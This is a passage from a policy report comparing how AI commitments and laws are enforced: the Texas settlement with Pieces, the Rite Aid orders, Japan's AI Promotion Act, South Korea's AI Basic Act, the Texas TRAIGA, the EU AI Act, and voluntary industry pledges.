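without finding a single severe error. When Pieces Technologies announced its millionth summary, before the settlement, its chief executive said it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even a million flawless summaries would have supported only a rate below three per million.

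One press release offers weak, indirect evidence that the advertising changed. In April 2025, Pieces and MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, announced that MetroHealth would use the software (MetroHealth, 2025). The announcement described the tools as "safe, secure and accurate" but gave no error rate. It also mentioned that Pieces had published a framework for reducing risks and reporting on safety. The change may not have helped hospitals much, because a company that stops publishing an error rate no longer has to explain it, and a hospital can't test a general claim that the tools are "accurate".

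In September 2025, a year into the assurance, Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and used its software in a new product called SmarterNotes. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* quotes the new owner promising that "every detail is accurate, complete". Taken literally, this is a bolder claim than the one that led to the settlement, because it allows for no errors. It is unclear whether the assurance covers SmarterNotes, or whether the attorney general has used the power to ask Pieces for information. No public report establishes that the company has complied.

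### Clauses that make a promise checkable

The Rite Aid orders and the Pieces assurance differ most in what someone could check without starting a new investigation.

| Clause | Rite Aid, 2010 | Rite Aid, 2024 | Pieces, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable duty | Few, mostly "reasonable" safeguards | A ban, deletion within 45 days, yearly accuracy tests | Explain any accuracy figure it advertises |
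| Responsible person | An employee the company chose | A senior manager, usually the chief executive, who certifies compliance every year | None |
| Outside audit | Every two years, on security | Every two years, on security but not on biometric accuracy | Optional |
| Published reports | None | None required, though the company must prepare a version fit for publication | None |
| Penalty for a breach | In the general law | In the general law | In the general law |

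When a duty is measurable, people who disagree about a company's good faith can still agree on whether it kept its promise. It is easier to tell whether a store uses facial recognition than whether its safeguards are reasonable, which lawyers can dispute for years. The attorney general could have required Pieces to have outside doctors check 3,000 randomly chosen summaries a year. If they found no severe errors, the company could advertise a severe error rate below 1 in 1,000, a weaker claim than 1 in 100,000 but one that hospitals could believe.

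Naming a responsible person matters most when that person has to sign something. Rite Aid's accountable employee under the 2010 order may have known about the supplier problems but lacked the authority to fix them. A chief executive has that authority and is likely to ask more questions before signing a certificate that could later be cited in a lawsuit.

An outside audit is useful only if someone reads it. The simplest improvement to either Rite Aid order would have been a clause requiring the assessor to send every report directly to the FTC. The FTC would still have needed staff to read the reports, and the Facebook audits show that a reassuring report can be wrong. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so the FTC's power to reject Rite Aid's choice was useful.

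Publishing the reports would let customers, journalists and competitors help review them. Since 2015, ASIC's policy has been to publish a summary of the outside expert's final report. Italy's competition authority has not done the same with the chatbot companies' compliance reports. Companies can reasonably ask to remove security details and trade secrets before publication.

A penalty works best when the undertaking states what triggers it. Commonwealth Financial Planning had to stop charging fees because it missed a deadline, which nobody could dispute. Under the Rite Aid orders, the FTC would have had to prove a breach and then persuade a court to impose a penalty. A company will agree to an automatic penalty only if it expects refusing to be worse, so a regulator that cannot sue or fine will find this clause the hardest to obtain.

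## New AI oversight bodies and their powers

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, contains no penalties. South Korea, Texas and the European Union have AI laws with penalties, but each has delayed or restricted the use of those penalties.

### Japan's law without penalties

Two articles of the Japanese act matter most to deployers, though neither imposes a fine for non-compliance. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice and "other necessary measures".

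Article 16 of the act does not mention public naming, though lawyers often describe naming as the act's main threat. Akira Komatsu, for example, writes in Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* that Article 16 allows the government to disclose the name of a company that breaks its obligations. According to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), the press reported when the bill went to parliament that naming might be introduced, but the government's guidelines of December 2025 do not refer to it. The government could probably name a company as one of its "other necessary measures", but it has no clear procedure for doing so.

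Japan also has no separate AI regulator. The prime minister leads an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, and a council of about 40 officials from across government supports it, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The draft AI budget for 2026 was 502.7 billion yen, of which 1.1 billion, or about 0.2 per cent, was for AI governance.

### What Japan asked of X

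On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements to Grok, which was producing sexualised pictures of real people. X had not replied, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The government also wanted X to report its plan to deal with the problem, and officials sent the company written questions about its safeguards against deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy or their right to control their likeness (Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026)). Onoda said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing improved.

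The request does not seem to have been a formal measure under the AI Promotion Act, because the government said it might still issue guidance based on the act if it saw no improvement (Bernama, 2026, citing Kyodo News). Onoda named X while discussing a request that the company had not yet met. There is no sign that the government published X's name as a sanction under Article 16, and officials did not describe this as the first use of Japan's naming power. Publishing the name would have added little, because newspapers around the world had been naming X for two weeks.

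There is also no good evidence that the request changed Grok. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), xAI announced its main restriction on editing photographs two days before Onoda spoke, when X was already under pressure from several other governments. The Cabinet Office may have written to X before the announcement, but X had not answered by 16 January. The limit on generating new images applied only where such images were illegal, so its effect in Japan depended on what Japanese law already prohibited.

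A similar case had arisen three months earlier with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, which people were using to make clips of Japanese anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October 2025 to prevent copyright infringement, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan urges OpenAI to address copyright issues* (2025). Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, later said that the government wanted OpenAI to get rights holders' permission in advance, instead of leaving them to opt out afterwards, and to let them request deletion (The Japan Times, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised improvements on 4 October, without giving details. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* reports that the company kept its opt-out policy at first. The government again mentioned Article 16 only as something it might use later.

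Other Japanese authorities have been more formal. The privacy regulator issued a warning to OpenAI in June 2023 over transparency and safeguards. According to *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025), the warning was not binding, and two years later the regulator had issued no more public warnings about generative AI and taken no specific enforcement action. In July 2026 the communications ministry named Google and X among five companies that had failed to publish information required by a law on online platforms (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28*, 2026). Japanese officials are evidently willing to name X when a statute sets out a procedure for handling breaches.

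### Japan's plan to add penalties

In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group acknowledged that some companies had already failed to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16 of the new act. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) that the group identified neither the companies nor the inquiries. If the government has the power to name companies that don't cooperate, this was a clear opportunity to use it.

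The working group had first met only three weeks earlier, when one member said that voluntary information-gathering was working in some areas but not in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Timing was also a problem because Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, which gives officials a weaker basis for asking about harm that is only likely.

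On 27 November a Japanese government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority over AI and introduce penalties (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026)). Under the working group's proposals, providers of very capable AI would have to guard against its misuse in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives. They would also have to report serious harm, and the government could demand information and recommend or order changes. A company would face a penalty for ignoring the government, for example by withholding a report or disobeying an order, but not simply for having poor safeguards. The outline does not specify the size of the penalties or define how capable an AI must be for the rules to apply.

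The bill would change little for most deployers. The working group was reluctant to put the same duties on a company that merely builds someone else's model into its product, and it wanted to leave other kinds of harm to existing laws and guidelines. If parliament passes the bill in this form, the government would still have to rely on persuasion or another law in a dispute like the one over Grok's images.

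The developers disagreed about how much regulation they wanted. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before a product's release.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it, but not to those that only use them. The Ministry of Science and ICT can demand documents, inspect company premises, and order companies to stop or correct violations.

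The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry can impose it for only three things:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan
- failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, which the act requires of large foreign providers
- disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

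For most other duties, such as keeping a human in charge of a high-impact system, the ministry must first find a violation and issue an order, and it can fine the company only if the company disobeys. The law therefore includes the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but the maximum fine is very low. A company that saves $300,000 by breaking the rule would still make a net gain if it were certain to pay the maximum once.

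Many chatbots come from abroad, and the representative gives officials someone to write to. Italy's competition authority, by contrast, received no reply when it first tried to notify DeepSeek. A foreign company must appoint a representative if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or if it had an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea.

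The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the earliest date for one is late January 2027. During that time, it says it will concentrate on advice and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The grace period should help companies that did not know about the rules, but we won't be able to tell from the first year whether companies respond to the fines.

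### Texas and its 60 days

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has much larger penalties than South Korea's law but covers less conduct. It bans developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage suicide or crime, produce child sexual abuse material or unlawfully discriminate. Intent is hard to prove. A company whose hiring tool rejects far more women than men does not break this law merely because of that difference, although it may break others.

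Only the attorney general can enforce the act. After receiving a complaint through its website, the attorney general's office can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations, and of how the company monitors it. New York City's officials lacked roughly this information when they tried to enforce the city's law on hiring tools. But the office can't use this power until someone complains, and New York City received two complaints in two years.

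A company that receives a notice has 60 days to cure the violation. It must also state in writing that it has done so, provide documents showing how, and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. If it does all this, the attorney general cannot sue.

A company that ignores the notice faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that it could have cured, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that a court considers incurable. It can also owe $2,000 to $40,000 for every day that it continues. If it carried on with a single curable violation for 30 days, it could owe up to

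$12,000 + 30 × $40,000 = $1,212,000

A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, or if it substantially follows the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

State agencies can separately suspend or revoke the licence of a business they regulate, or fine it up to $100,000, if a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends it. For a hospital or an insurer, losing a licence would be far worse than the fine. The act also created a seven-member advisory council, which cannot issue binding rules.

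It is unclear how many companies have received a notice since the law took effect in January 2026. The law does not require the attorney general to publish notices or successful cures, so the public may hear only about companies that end up in court.

### Fines and warnings in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the largest fines of the four regimes. Article 99 sets three maximums, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

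- €35 million or 7 per cent for a prohibited practice, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason
- €15 million or 3 per cent for breaking most other duties, including those of deployers
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

For small companies, the maximum fine is whichever figure is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million can therefore be fined at most €60,000 for breaking a deployer's duty, rather than €15 million.

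Article 99 also allows warnings and other non-monetary measures, but does not define a warning or require one before a fine. Each of the 27 member states writes its own rules and decides how far it can fine its own public bodies. A company could receive a warning in one country and a fine in another for the same conduct. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how far the company cooperated and what it did to reduce the harm, so responding quickly to a regulator's letter could lower a company's fine.

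Besides fining companies, national authorities can demand documents and, where necessary, access to the data used to train a high-risk system. If they find that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, they can restrict or ban the system in their own country.

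Many of the duties behind these powers do not apply yet. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, grading students and assessing credit, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an employer that supervises a hiring tool badly isn't breaking the Act's rules on human oversight, though it may be breaking data protection or discrimination law. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and fines for breaking them have been possible since August 2025.

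The European Commission directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models. These companies have had duties since August 2025, including publishing a summary of their training data, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company for ignoring any of these demands, which is the power Japan now wants.

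If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the matter, much as Italy's competition authority did with DeepSeek. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

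The main uncertainty is how many of the 27 EU countries had a properly staffed authority by December 2026. Every country had to appoint its authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. Denmark was among the few that met it, giving the job to its digital government agency. Spain had already created a dedicated AI agency, and Italy gave its market supervision role to the national cybersecurity agency in a law passed in September 2025. The AI Act requires countries to report every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff, but an appointed authority may still have only a handful of people who can examine an AI system. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research, funding and policy rather than enforcement.

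The table compares the regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Japan | South Korea | Texas | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Can ask, with no penalty for refusing | Yes, including inspections, but only in exceptional cases during the grace period | Yes, after a complaint | Yes, with fines for misleading answers |
| Publish names | Not mentioned in the act, but possibly allowed | No specific power | Lawsuits are public, but notices need not be | Depends mainly on national law |
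| Order changes | No | Yes | Through the courts | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
| Fine | None | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Up to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Staff | No separate regulator, and a council of about 40 officials | Part of a ministry | Part of the attorney general's office | More than 125 in the AI Office in 2025, and an unclear number in national authorities |
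| First results | Requests to OpenAI and X, apparently outside the act's formal powers | No fines before late January 2027 | Unclear, because companies can settle cases privately by curing them | Fines on model developers possible only since August 2026 |

### Pledges to the White House

Developers have also made promises directly to governments, with no regulator to enforce them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. The commitments included having outsiders test models before release, publishing the models' limitations, and protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

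The White House assigned no one to check the commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. Some were also too vague to check. A company that promises to "prioritize" research on risks to society can claim success after almost any amount of research. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might have been able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would first have had to prove what the company had promised.

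*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed scoring system to assess all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what they had made public. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company could guard its model weights well and score zero because it had published nothing about its security, and it has good reason to keep those details from thieves. It could still publish an outside auditor's conclusion without the details. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the good behaviour was due to the pledge. A company selling to cautious businesses might have tested its models and published their limitations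 without the pledge.

In September 2026, after meeting President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which was more specific about checks than the previous pledge. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give their oversight staff enough authority, and to let outsiders evaluate them. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on these controls.

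The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC, which had punished Facebook and Twitter for breaking their promises. The reports go to a committee of the company's board, as Rite Aid's test results would have under its 2024 order. An independent committee may ask harder questions than managers would, but outsiders will learn its conclusions only if someone publishes them.

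In early December the White House's AI task force added deadlines to the commitment. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, writes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. The deadlines make part of the commitment easy to check, such as whether a company has an outside evaluator by the end of 2026. It is much harder to establish whether the evaluator has enough access to find a serious problem, and meeting the four deadlines wouldn't show that.

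### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's latest pledge is less specific. King Charles invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn of 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted ten principles. By early December, the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment.

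LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind the companies at all. The reported terms include no deadlines, outside audits or progress reports. Researchers could score the companies on the principles, as they did with the 2023 commitments, but they would first have to decide what counts as an honest model. Four of the five companies named above also made promises to the ICO. The ICO can demand information from those four and fine them, but the Ditchley Foundation has no legal power over any of them.
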